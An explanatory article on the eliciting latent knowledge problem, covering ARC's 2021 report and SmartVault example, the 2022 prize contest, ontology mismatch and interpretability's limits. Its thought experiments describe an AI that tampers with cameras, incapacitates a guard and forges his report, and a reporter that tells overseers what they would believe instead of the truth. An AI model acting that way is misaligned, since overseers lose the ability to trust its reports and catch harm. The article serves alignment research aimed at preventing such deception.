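# Interpretability and the Eliciting Latent Knowledge Problem: The 2021 Report, the 2022 Prize and Mechanistic Anomaly Detection

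## The eliciting latent knowledge problem and its contest

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. A machine-learning model may come to rely on facts about the world that help with its task but that its human overseers cannot see. The problem is how to train such a model to report those facts truthfully when asked, even when nobody can check the answer.

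Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave the problem its name and its standard example. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was then about a year old and consisted of Christiano and Xu; Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Other researchers had worried about closely related problems for a decade. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Early in 2022, ARC ran a prize contest that drew 197 proposals. Many of them relied on the numbers a network computes internally, which connects the problem to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

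### The diamond in the vault

In the example, a diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery well enough to stop a clever robber, and so builds an AI to do it. The core of this AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs a prediction of what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The AI then searches many action sequences for one whose predicted footage the second model rates highly.

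This training is vulnerable because people judge the footage rather than the room itself. Some sequences of actions swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and produce footage that looks as good as footage of a failed robbery. Scott Alexander's essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simple example in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The human rater sees a diamond and approves, so training pushes the AI towards letting thieves tape up photographs. Alexander adds that the thief has not outwitted the security system, since the training only rewarded good ratings.

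More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them but don't want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat every sensor at once, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard against the vault's own AI is already in an arms race with it. A human guard who walks in to check amounts to one more sensor, and in the case that worries them most, the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report.

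Their alternative is to try asking the predictor. If it correctly forecasts what a camera will show after somebody has tampered with the camera, then its computation must take the tampering into account somewhere. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the photograph on the lens. If the answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

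### Two reporters that pass the same test

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as first inferring what is happening and then turning the result into video. They add a second output component, the reporter, which uses the first stage of that computation to answer questions in ordinary language.

Training a reporter requires examples with correct answers, and people can supply those only for scenes they understand. The obvious plan is to let a weak AI run the vault, perhaps with some clumsy tampering that anybody could spot, and have people answer questions about what happened. The hope is that a reporter that gets these easy cases right will also answer truthfully in the hard ones. This is a reasonable hope because the predictor already has a model of the scene, and putting that model into words may be the most natural way to answer.

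The desired reporter is the direct translator, which converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. An undesired alternative is the human simulator, which outputs the answer a person would give after seeing the predicted footage.

Christiano and colleagues make the difference precise by modelling both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a graph of variables with arrows between them, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. Multiplying these together gives a probability for every complete state of affairs:

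P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference in a Bayes net means fixing the observed variables and computing the probability of each value the others could take. Sampling from the net is easy, but inference can take a great deal of computation because it requires finding good explanations for the observations. In the vault example, the predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, infers everything else, and outputs probabilities for the second part of the video. The intermediate variables range from the voltage on a wire to the location of the diamond. The person labelling the scene has a different net and infers its values from the actions and the whole video.

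Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator carries over only the video and the actions, then does inference in the human's net as a person would.

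Now take Alexander's theft and put the same question, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", in three versions of it.

| What happens | What a person watching concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails and the diamond stays | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes it; the photograph hangs crooked, with its edge in view | Somebody has stolen it | No | No |
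| The robber takes it; the photograph fits perfectly | It is there | No | Yes |

People can label the failed robbery and the crooked photograph correctly, so these cases can go into the training set, but both reporters answer them correctly. The reporters differ only on the perfect photograph, where a labeller working from the footage cannot determine the true answer. A labeller who tried would write "yes", and training would then favour the human simulator.

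Let H(v, a, q) be the answer a human gives to question q after seeing video v and actions a. Every training label is a value of H, which is exactly the function the human simulator computes. The direct translator computes a different function, T(z, q), where z is the state the predictor has inferred. At best, T(z, q) = H(v, a, q) on every training example, and both reporters have zero error. If the human mislabels any example, the simulator fits the training data better. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because they think care could make them very rare and the problem is hard enough with perfect labels.

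Endless other rules also fit the training data, such as answering correctly except in 2022, when the answer is always "banana". Christiano and colleagues ignore these because they expect ordinary regularizers (penalties that favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well) to rule them out. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it is a coherent rule, perhaps even a simple one. If training settles on it, the search will again favour tampering that fools people.

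### Builder, breaker and the worst case

The argument so far is one round of a game that ARC uses as its research method. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter. A "breaker" answers with a test case, which describes how the predictor and the human might think. The builder says which reporter the training should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it might produce instead. The builder may then object that the test case is inconsistent, or that the training would produce the good reporter after all. If the objection holds, the breaker has to find a new test case. Otherwise, the builder needs a new method. Nobody runs any code, and both sides may leave details vague, as a mathematician leaves a proof informal, so long as they could fill them in on demand.

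The breaker has the easier job because the builder must rule out any failure the breaker shows to be possible. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses an early proposal to catch hidden tampering through its resemblance to visible tampering. Under this proposal, changing one late step in the plan should make the tampering visible. ARC replied with an AI whose first action is to install a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a fingerprint fixed in advance. Changing any step then prevents the tampering, so there is no visible version to compare with. The example is far-fetched, and ARC claimed only that such failures are possible, without estimating how probable they are.

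Under this worst-case standard, a method fails if any plausible way for the model to think would defeat it. Christiano and colleagues defend the standard mainly by arguing that a method that works on AI at about the human level might stop working soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning, and leave too few months to find another. They also think that ruling out ideas on paper is quicker than implementing them, and that simplified cases are easier to reason about than real ones. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, made a related argument in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that alignment theory has no natural feedback to show whether an insight is worth anything, so people can easily spend years on "fake progress". Rejecting an idea as soon as anyone can imagine it failing at least gives a clear result by the end of the day.

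Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real network is a tidy Bayes net. They argue, however, that a capable model might plausibly use something like Bayes-net inference as part of its reasoning, and that it would be odd for a method to work on a messy network but fail on a tidy one. They also tried other simple test cases and found that similar counterexamples applied. Their argument seems sound as a basis for disqualifying methods, but it doesn't show how often real networks would fall into the bad case. Simply training on easy questions might work well enough in practice, as they acknowledge. They were also fairly hopeful about the worst case. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

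In the formal problem, a solution must also be competitive with an "unaligned benchmark", the model a developer would train without trying to make it honest. The builder must supply a version that also answers questions, takes a similar amount of computation to train, runs in similar time, and does about as well at the original task. Ideally the extra computation would grow more slowly than the benchmark's own. If the honest version is much more expensive or performs much worse, somebody will have a strong incentive to build the benchmark instead.

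An exchange in the comments on the contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, illustrates this requirement. A participant suggested rewarding the AI for thinking in human concepts, to prevent a mismatch between its concepts and ours. The reply was that this might produce a weaker predictor, so a developer who skipped the step would get ahead. The approach could still be a sensible policy if the loss were small and developers coordinated, but ARC was not looking for a solution of that form.

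### What counts as a plain failure

To win a round, the breaker must show that the model understands the question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer despite knowing the right one. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of knowing. Their working test is, roughly, whether some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions. The standard example is a model that correctly predicts the consequences of a theft but denies that the theft happened.

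The 2021 report also avoids borderline questions. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, "the diamond is in the room" is plainly false. If someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years with other carbon atoms, the right answer is unclear, and a reporter does not fail by giving either answer.

In another of their examples, a man called Bob has tiny machines in his brain. When asked for a random number, he says "7" because of the machines. A reporter that attributes this to chance has not failed, since people have no better explanation for such choices. But suppose the machines have taken over the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts, and they make him say that the capital of France is Paris. The explanation "He learned it at school" is then false, and a reporter that offers it has failed.

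Christiano and colleagues call this restricted problem "narrow" ELK and think there is a good chance that solving it would be enough for safety. They reason that if AI systems can keep people safe and tell them truthfully that they are safe, people can take their time over the harder questions.

### Why interpretability looked like a natural answer

If the knowledge is somewhere in the network, one might look for it directly instead of using a reporter. By 2021, researchers in mechanistic interpretability were attempting something similar by working out, piece by piece, how a network computes its outputs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described networks in terms of features and circuits. A feature is something the network detects, and it corresponds to a single neuron or a weighted combination of neurons in a layer; a circuit is a set of features and the connections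 between them. In an image classifier called InceptionV1, they found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, and they traced how the network detects cars by combining features for wheels and windows. They also found neurons that respond to unrelated things, including one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they regarded such neurons as a major obstacle. Christiano was still enthusiastic. In *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, from around November 2021, he listed among the possible uses of the work finding out what a model knows about the world, so as to judge its outputs better. He singled out an experiment in which switching off a set of curve-detecting neurons reduced a network's accuracy by 3.3 per cent and a hand-written replacement recovered about half of that loss, though he thought the evidence preliminary. In the vault example,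 the hope is to find the neuron for "the diamond is in the room" and read it. Christiano and colleagues did not think this would work in the worst case.

### The contest

ARC opened the contest in January 2022. It first planned to judge entries until about the end of the month, but later set the deadline at 15 February. Karnofsky said the contest was mostly meant to find people ARC might hire, but he urged readers to enter even if they didn't want to work there.

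Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy. To earn $5,000, an entry had to handle every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that a breaker would have to add something new to the test case to defeat it, but it did not have to solve ELK. The full $50,000 was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. During the contest, ARC might reply to a popular idea with a new counterexample and expect later entries to handle that too.

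An entry had to survive all the listed difficulties at once. Entrants had to assume that the predictor's net could be arbitrarily large and the human's much simpler, that tampering could leave no trace for any later experiment to reveal, and that a reporter might be able to infer what people would believe before it could infer what was true. ARC also advised entrants that better training data would probably not be enough, and that they should "open up the black box" by making the training objective depend on the model's structure as well as its behaviour.

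Four people received a total of $11,000 for proposals that predated the contest. The first round covered all proposals submitted before 14 January. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, there were 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, and ARC awarded $70,000 to eight of them. Sam Marks received the most, $20,000. Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible as a board member.

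Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, and the 32 prizes awarded came to $250,000, or a little under $8,000 each on average.

Whether a submission won a prize is weak evidence of whether its idea works. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) warned that some interesting submissions had not met the bar for a prize, that many decisions were fuzzy, and that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest. A few submissions contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already thought about, and entrants converged on the same ideas more than it had expected. ARC sorted about 90 per cent of the submissions into families and published at least one counterexample to every family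 that won a prize.

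## When a network's concepts do not match human ones

Direct translation looked easy in the vault example because the reporter only had to find the diamond among the predictor's points in space. Another predictor might represent the world so differently that nothing in its model corresponds to "diamond" in any simple way. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of basic things and categories that a model of the world uses. They treat ontology identification, the task of finding the right correspondence, as a special case of ELK. In this case, the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds somehow to the human's, and the difficulty is working out how.

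### Older statements of the problem

The earliest write-up they knew of was de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which concerned an agent's goals. De Blanc imagined an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, and its new model has no clearly defined atoms. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, because the agent cannot plan until it settles what its old goal means in the new model.

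De Blanc's tentative solution was a pair of maps between the old model and the new one, chosen so that either model could simulate the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, taking an action there and translating the result back should give roughly the result of taking that action in the new model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, but it has five, and the agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, the program matched left end to left end and right end to right end, and split the middle square of the new corridor about evenly between the two middle squares of the old one, so the agent still heads for the right-hand end.

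Christiano and colleagues think this method would fail if someone tampered with the sensors. Suppose the world is in state X, but the sensors have been altered so that it looks to a human like state Y. The correct translation of X is "a situation where the sensors look like Y". But the maps score best if they send X to Y itself, because the human's model then reproduces exactly what the sensors show. This is the same mistake the human simulator makes. De Blanc had not claimed to solve the worst case, and described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

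De Blanc's organisation, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), kept returning to the subject. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Nate Soares about an agent that must use its senses to infer the larger universe that contains it. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, uses the example of an AI whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Its builders might not know what diamond is ultimately made of. Or they might know, but still be unable to find diamonds in the AI's representation of its surroundings, which is the difficulty that matters for ELK.

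The entry also describes how an AI could fail if it can only consider universes made of classical atoms and then encounters the experimental evidence for quantum physics. Its simplest remaining explanation would be that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls the AI's webcam. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, and its behavior in our universe would be hard to predict.

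In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth asked the more general question of which things in the world, if any, the variables in a person's model correspond to. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts for an AI to please. The concept "tree" is easier to match to something in the world. The same pattern occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others, so an alien with a very different model of the world could still pick it out.

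Christiano and colleagues regard Wentworth's problem as essentially the same as ontology identification. They think anyone who finds ELK important should give MIRI's researchers a good deal of the credit, and they considered calling their own report "narrow ontology identification". Their version leaves out the borderline questions that interested MIRI. It also assumes a predictor trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its error. A model trained this way may contain nothing that a person would recognise as a picture of the world.

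### Why better training data did not get around it

ARC encountered the mismatch while trying to change the training data so that a human simulator would no longer fit it. One way is to have a trusted person operate the vault's machinery, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose people could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks those and sees nothing wrong. The direct translator gets this example right, but a reporter that imitates the observer gets it wrong.

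The breaker responds with a more thorough human simulator, which does the best inference it can in the human's net. In effect it checks all hundred vulnerabilities. It goes wrong in training only where the predictor has missed the operator's trick. The direct translator also goes wrong in those cases, so the translator does no better on any training example. After training, the vault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows, and the simulator would then report that all is well.

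If humans lack the necessary knowledge, AI could help them acquire it. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for everything people do to improve their understanding, from reading books to running experiments, and imagine AI assistants speeding all of it up. These assistants might themselves be dangerous, so several proposals try to make them safe by training AI only on tasks that break down into pieces small enough for a person to check. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that these proposals succeed. An operator with the new knowledge could then stage tampering that even perfect inference in the old human net would not reveal.

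The breaker objects that science may need too much computation. Gradient descent found the predictor's model because it fitted the data, and nothing guarantees that science would reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could well take much more computation to train. Since a solution to ELK is allowed only a little more computation than the unaligned benchmark, it might reach that limit before human understanding catches up. A builder could answer this objection by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but ARC did not see how to show it.

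The next idea is to let humans adopt the results of gradient descent directly. A speculative scheme called imitative generalization searches possible changes to the human's net for the one that lets people, with AI help, make the best predictions. It penalizes changes that people find improbable. If the search is as efficient as ordinary training, humans end up with the best model that the budget allows, and an operator can use it to label even the transistor attack.

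In the worst case, the best model has no node for "diamond" or "robber". It might instead have a node with the old name but a different meaning, which could be worse because people might not notice the change. A person who adopted this model could predict the footage very well but could not use the model to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

Christiano and colleagues did not think this made the problem hopeless. They imagined aliens simulating our universe and giving us the program, enough computing power to run it, and a way to observe ourselves inside it. Discovering the program's rules unaided might take civilisation tens of thousands of years, but if we had the program, matching its parts to things we know might take only a few years. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it. But they wanted to explain how people would recognise the right match for any model, and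 choosing between rival interpretations is a large problem in itself.

### How concepts might fail to match

The usual example of a mismatch comes from physics. Humans might describe the world in terms of solid objects and fluids while the AI represents it as atoms, or humans might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues found such cases useful as examples but did not expect them to occur. They also thought a mismatch in physics would be relatively easy to handle, since people could trace how the AI's structures give rise to the familiar ones.

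An AI's concepts can also be coarser than human ones. An AI might forecast the long-term course of a society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. It could still predict what individuals say, because their statements appear in the data. A reporter for this AI could easily learn to repeat what people would say about themselves instead of deriving an answer from the AI's principles.

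ARC worried most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not be anything a person would call a concept. The AI might mix rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about particular things, or reason from a tangle of correlations that has no hierarchy. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some of the internal structure but not much of the rest. This is weak evidence for alien concepts, since researchers may not have worked out the familiar ones yet, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. Arbital offers some support for taking the worry seriously before any AI does new physics, because a change in the most efficient way to represent diamonds could cause the same trouble and is likely to come much earlier.

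### A world made of cells

To check that the argument still holds when made precise, an appendix to the 2021 report restates it in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway invented. Each cell is alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives to the next step, and a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive. All other cells are dead at the next step.

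The predictor has learned these rules. It considers whole histories of the grid, discards those that conflict with what the sensors have recorded, and uses the rest to predict. Humans cannot see individual cells, only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They infer objects from how these totals change. In their model, a type D object has size 5 and moves diagonally, while a type A object has size 4 and stays still. When two objects collide they become "active", meaning that they grow and shrink at random. At each step, an active patch has a 10 per cent chance of settling down and a 2 per cent chance of producing a new D. Humans treat these percentages as basic facts about their world, but all of this behaviour follows from the rules for cells that the predictor has learned.

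Suppose somebody asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place at step 34. The direct translator stores the pattern of cells that makes up a D. It goes through the predictor's possible histories and adds up the probabilities of those in which this pattern appears at that place and step. The human simulator extracts the block totals from the same histories, infers objects from them as a human would, and reports how probable a D then seems. If an unfamiliar arrangement of cells produces the same totals as a D, only the simulator will report a D.

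### Penalizing complexity

With both reporters specified, one can ask which is the simpler program. There is a natural reason to expect the translator to win. It needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator needs the whole human model, including how the concepts relate to one another and how to do inference with them. Training could therefore add a regularizer that penalizes complexity and minimize

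error on the questions + λ × complexity of the reporter

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. In its sketch of the method, ARC measures complexity by adding up the squares of the reporter's parameters. The first term is zero for both reporters, so the simpler one wins, whatever the value of λ.

In the Game of Life, the result depends on how big the objects are. The translator has to store each object's whole pattern, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator has to store how humans think objects behave, which grows more slowly because even an object made of a million cells may still "move diagonally at speed 1".

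The following numbers are purely illustrative. Let there be five types of object, each with a pattern that fills a box of n cells, and let the translator spend one bit on each cell. Let the simulator spend 10,000 bits on the human method of inference and 200 bits on the rules for each type of object. It also stores two numbers for each type, such as a size and a speed, at about log₂ n bits apiece. Then

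translator = 5n bits

simulator = 10,000 + 5 × (200 + 2 log₂ n) bits

| Box around each object | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) | Simpler program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 cells | 125 | 11,046 | Translator |
| 47 × 47 cells | 11,045 | 11,111 | Translator |
| 48 × 48 cells | 11,520 | 11,112 | Simulator |
| 1,000 × 1,000 cells | 5,000,000 | 11,199 | Simulator |

The simulator becomes the simpler program once each pattern has 2,223 cells. Beyond that size, the penalty pushes training towards the bad reporter, and a stronger penalty pushes it harder in that direction.

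Christiano and colleagues also considered training a separate reporter for a single kind of question. A translator that recognises only one type of object needs n bits, while the simulator still needs the whole human model. With the same numbers, this moves the crossing point from 2,223 cells to 11,135 but does not remove it. A participant in the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* made the same objection about the vault, that a strong demand for simplicity can rule out the direct translator when the predictor is very large and sophisticated.

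The calculation assumes that patterns do not compress. A repeating pattern would take far less than one bit per cell, and the crossing point would move up or vanish. A translator might also avoid storing the pattern by keeping a few facts about an object and searching the predictor's model for whatever fits them. ARC thought this promising. In its example, the predictor reasons about quarks, and diamond is described to it as something rare, hard and sparkly that appears in the Earth's mantle. The main obstacle is that the search also has to exclude the human simulator, since what the simulator labels a diamond fits the same facts.

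ARC gives a version closer to home, in which the question is how many people are in a room and the predictor's model moves from rigid bodies to molecules, then to atoms, then to fields. Each layer could make the translation longer, while the human's model stays the same size. They admit that this example is unrealistic and that the physical world is only finitely complex. Whether a complexity penalty would fail in practice therefore depends on how far a real network's concepts lie from human ones. (ARC's other penalties, on computing time for instance, try to exploit different weaknesses of the simulator.)

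### Do capable minds arrive at the same concepts?

If networks tend to learn roughly human concepts, the patterns to store stay small and the translator stays simple. This is the hope behind Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of his research agenda, states the hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. The review separates this from the claim that a particular piece of mathematics describes those abstractions. A theorem about the mathematics does not show that real systems learn the abstractions it describes. The review formally proves several of Wentworth's theorems but is critical of the agenda's progress and its relevance to alignment.

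*Natural Latents* (2025) sets out conditions that guarantee that a concept carries over from one ontology to another. For two observations, the concept must be exactly computable from either one, and the observations must be independent once its value is known. Suppose two photographs of the vault, taken from different angles, both show clearly whether the diamond is there, and everything else in them varies independently. "The diamond is there" then meets both conditions. Now suppose two thermometers each have their own random error. The true temperature explains why their readings agree, but it fails the first condition because neither reading determines it exactly. Such concepts may still meet the conditions approximately, which is the usual case in practice, but *Natural Latents* states that sometimes no concept meets them even approximately. In the vault, tampering can break the first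 condition. If a perfect photograph is taped over the lens, nobody can compute from the footage whether the diamond is there.

A reader of Wentworth's *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project intro* distinguished useful abstractions from unique ones. Many ways of dividing up the world might be useful, but alignment becomes much easier only if there is a single way that humans and AI both find. The reader took competing scientific schools as evidence against uniqueness, but was still hopeful that an AI could learn enough abstractions for ours to be among them.

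Researchers can test part of this on real networks by comparing the activations that different networks compute for the same inputs. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network handles images and the other text. As evidence, they showed that similarity scores between networks rose with capability.

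Some of that rise was an artefact of network size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that many similarity measures give unrelated networks a positive score, which grows with the number of activations per input relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each image was paired with the wrong text, then repeated the comparison, including the search for the best layers. They counted only the similarity above the level found in the shuffled data.

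This correction removed most of the convergence seen in measures of overall geometry. The networks still matched on which items lie closest to a given one, but not on how far away those neighbours were. The measure of shared neighbours was never very vulnerable to the artefact, because two unrelated networks, with ten neighbours per item among 1,001 items, would share 1 per cent of them by chance, however wide the networks are.

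*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the overall measures are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the items with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links two networks share. On this measure, the convergence remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction and generally grew with the networks' capacity.

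When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement weakened and the trend with capacity flattened. Their formula gives two distances that differ by 1 per cent a weight of 0.99 on the most tolerant setting, 0.37 on the middle one and practically zero on the strictest, so a poor score on the strictest setting is weak evidence that two networks have different concepts.

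This is the best recent evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Networks trained on different kinds of data group many of the same things together, and they do so more as they become more capable. Christiano and colleagues had thought models might become less comprehensible as they reached and passed human ability. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so human concepts may have entered through the data. Gröger and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes convergence partly to shared training data. ARC's predictor learns from camera footage and actions instead. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), which studies this kind of model, whether such models converge is still largely unexplored.

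Networks' representations could also match each other without matching people's. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a prediction about human brains from the hypothesis. If scale and the other supposed causes of convergence push models towards an ideal representation of reality, and brains share that representation, then each cause should also bring models closer to recorded brain activity. Even strong evidence for this prediction would leave it unclear what the shared representation is about. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports no consensus on what networks are converging to.

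*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure does not establish that two models represent the same thing, because of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If horses set off a certain mental state, and so do cows on dark nights, the state might mean "horse" or "horse, or cow on a dark night". In the vault example, a network's concept might be "diamond" or "diamond, or perfect photograph of one". Two networks could agree about the neighbours of every ordinary image and both have only the second concept. Tests on ordinary images cannot tell the two concepts apart. This objection bears most directly on ELK because a reporter has to get exactly this distinction right.

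Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that AI might think in familiar terms, but said nobody knew enough to be confident of it. Under the worst-case standard, that uncertainty is enough for the breaker. To remove the counterexample, evidence would have to make a serious mismatch implausible, and partial agreement about neighbours falls well short of that. The same evidence is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants to know whether an ordinary reporter will probably work on the next model. ARC could not say whether ontology identification was 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty of ELK or only 5 per cent, because a predictor might also run its own learning or planning processes, and a reporter would have to reach the latent knowledge inside those too.

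## Why looking inside the network was not held to be enough

A reporter trained on people's answers may end up repeating what people believe. In a short appendix on mechanistic interpretability, Christiano and colleagues explained why they did not think researchers could avoid this problem by studying the predictor itself. They saw interpreting a network and training a reporter as closely related tasks that become difficult in the same cases. Their main questions were how complicated interpretations would have to become and how researchers, or the tools they build, would decide which interpretations are correct.

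### When one neuron is enough

Suppose a single neuron is active exactly when the predictor has inferred that the diamond is in the room. A researcher could find this neuron by going through the network by hand, then check it before approving any plan, and would not need a reporter.

Training would probably find the same neuron. The simplest reporter multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. A developer can add a sparsity penalty, which charges for weights in proportion to their size and tends to push most of them to exactly zero. Training then minimizes

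error on the questions + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights and λ again sets the strength of the penalty. A reporter that puts all its weight on the diamond neuron makes no errors and pays for only one weight, so this is roughly where training should end up. In this case it makes little difference which method a developer uses.

Both methods could also pick the wrong neuron. A predictor that models the people watching might have a neuron for "a human thinks there is a diamond", which would be active in all the same training scenes as the neuron for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues thought researchers might rule it out by looking at how it relates to other neurons. They didn't spell out the check, but one possibility in the vault is to compare the two neurons' connections. A neuron for the diamond should depend on what the robber does with his hands, and should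 help determine what a working camera will show. A neuron for human belief should depend on the predicted footage, including any photograph taped over the lens. With only two candidates and a manageable number of connections, a person could trace the connections and tell the neurons apart.

Few concepts are likely to be this easy, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things and one concept may involve many neurons.

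### How an interpretation can invent what it finds

ELK is hard when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals. In the worst case Christiano and colleagues consider, the function that identifies the concept is more complex than the whole predictor. A reporter can then essentially "make up" the structure that its evaluators, or interpretability researchers, are looking for.

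Codes work in a similar way. The coded message XQZP, for example, is read with a key whose letters give the number of places to shift each letter of the message back through the alphabet, with A for no shift, B for one place and so on. The key FQUL turns XQZP into SAFE, and the key RCML turns it into GONE. Because the key is as long as the message, every four-letter word has a key that produces it, and whoever chooses the key decides the word. Someone whose interpretation takes more information to write down than the network it describes has about as much freedom to choose the result.

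Labels from people narrow down the possible rules for reading the predictor's internal state, but they still leave more than one. Suppose everything the predictor infers about a scene fits into ten yes-or-no values. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and a rule for deciding whether the diamond is there must give an answer for each. If people label 1,000 states correctly, 24 remain open, and 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 different rules agree with every label. Nearly all of these rules are arbitrary, and a preference for simplicity would rule them out. But the direct translator and the human simulator are both sensible rules, and they disagree only about states that people cannot label.

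The very worst case, in which the translator must be far bigger than the predictor, may be impossible. The part of the predictor's computation that tracks a fact cannot be bigger than the predictor itself, so perhaps the translator need not be much bigger either, apart from whatever it takes to describe the human concepts. That would make the translator easier to find, but it wouldn't guarantee that training produces it, because a translator one thousandth as complex as an enormous predictor could still be far more complex than a human simulator.

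Later work on interpretability made the worry about invented structure precise. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a standard for saying that an algorithm explains a network. A researcher pairs each variable in the algorithm with some part of the network, changes the variable, makes the matching change in the network, and compares the results. If the results agree for all such changes, the algorithm and the network have the same counterfactual behaviour. In one example, a network receives two pairs of objects. It has to work out whether the objects in each pair match, and then whether the two pairs give the same answer. Researchers can build a network by hand to follow these steps. They could not tell from a trained network's weights whether it did so, but they could learn a reversible translation of the network under which the algorithm fitted.

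Like a reporter, that translation is trained, and the value of the test depends on how powerful the translation is allowed to be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently powerful translation can map any neural network to any algorithm. Every explanation then passes the test, so passing is no evidence that an explanation is correct. Most interpretability papers avoid this by using only linear translations, which are weighted sums of activations. This is sound if networks encode their features linearly, but that is a hypothesis and may not hold for all networks. Without that assumption, researchers have no principled way to weigh a translation's accuracy against its complexity. The 2021 appendix had made a very similar argument informally.

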